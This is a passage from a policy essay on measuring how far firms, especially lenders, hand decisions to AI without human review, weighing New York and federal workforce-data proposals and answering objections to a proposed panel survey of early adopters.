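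| Workforce Transparency Act | Voluntary usage data | Introduced in April, referred to a Senate committee |

Most of these measures count lost jobs, which could come long after delegation or not at all. Experts cited in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) expect AI to change the tasks people do at work more than it causes mass unemployment. California also has a public tracker based on unemployment insurance claims, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026). A loan officer who keeps her job but no longer decides who gets a loan would not appear in that tracker.

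New York's layoff notices suggest that self-reporting can be unreliable. Giella reports that no notice cited AI in the year after the state added its question about AI. Challenger's national tally includes 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total. The two sources cover different places and count layoffs differently, but it is hard to believe that AI played no part in any of the New York layoffs. An employment lawyer told Giella that the checkbox will mean little without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

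Of the six, only the AI Labor Information Act would come close to covering human review of AI decisions. It would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees and all publicly traded ones, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). They would have to describe the tasks AI performs and any human oversight, and could pay up to $500 for each day a report was late. Since a monthly audit could count as oversight, the report would not show whether anyone reviewed decisions before they took effect.

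It would also be slow. Reports for each calendar year would be due by March 1 of the following year, so if the act applied to 2027, a lender that began delegating that January would not have to report it until March 2028. The act might still be more useful than it looks, because according to Mondaq the state's labor department could add its own reporting requirements. These could include the module's question about review.

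Governor Hochul may not sign the AI Labor Information Act. Supporters were still urging her to sign it in late August (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). She must act by the end of the year on any bill the legislature sends her (National Law Review, *Governor Hochul Re-Elected*, 2026). In November she vetoed a different AI bill, which would have required accuracy warnings, because she found it inflexible. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against that bill (WXXI News, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026).

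Others want better statistics instead of new duties to report job losses. In *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation asked the Census Bureau to collect firms' spending on AI and to test a separate item on AI agents. Data on agent spending would suggest where to look for delegation, but wouldn't show which decisions the agents make. The Foundation also asked the Bureau to publish how many firms leave each trial question blank, which a delegation panel should do too. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026), a task force set up by NVIDIA and the Special Competitive Studies Project made 19 recommendations on December 2, some of them on labor data, and called for action within 12 to 24 months.

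### Objections to the panel

Early adopters differ from other firms, so a change among them may never spread, and nobody should scale the panel's figures up to a national estimate. The comparison sample gives a better idea of the level elsewhere. Only several years of data could show whether changes really appear in the panel first. Until then the panel would be an experiment, and its first warnings would deserve less trust than later ones backed by a track record.

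Firms may also change their answers once a threshold matters. Some policies tie consequences directly to a statistic. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). That is reasonable for the jobless rate, because no single employer can change it much. But in a panel of 250 lenders, a dozen could keep the figure below its threshold by calling a monthly audit "review", so a warning should trigger only phone calls and another survey. Audits make false answers riskier, but if lawmakers attached penalties to the threshold, many firms would probably leave the panel or stop answering frankly.

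The objection that a large general survey would be better value is harder to answer. Adding the question about review to BTOS would be cheap, and far more firms would answer it. If there is money for only one, it should go to the BTOS question. But the panel can follow a single lender from drafted memos to unreviewed loans and check what the lender reports, which would be impractical with 117,000 businesses. If the question were already in BTOS, the panel could also do without its own comparison sample, which accounts for $800,000 of the $1.9 million.

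Finally, delegation may be a good thing, and a warning that frightened the 18 lenders in the invented case into reversing it would then do harm. The team should therefore also collect data on results, such as how many loans go unpaid and how many refusals the lender reverses after a complaint. Loans can take years to go bad, so for lending this evidence will often come after the warning.

A rise in the number of firms that could no longer make a decision without AI deserves attention even when the AI works well and customers are happy. A lender with an excellent model and no loan officers, for example, has no fallback if the supplier doubles its price or the model starts making mistakes.
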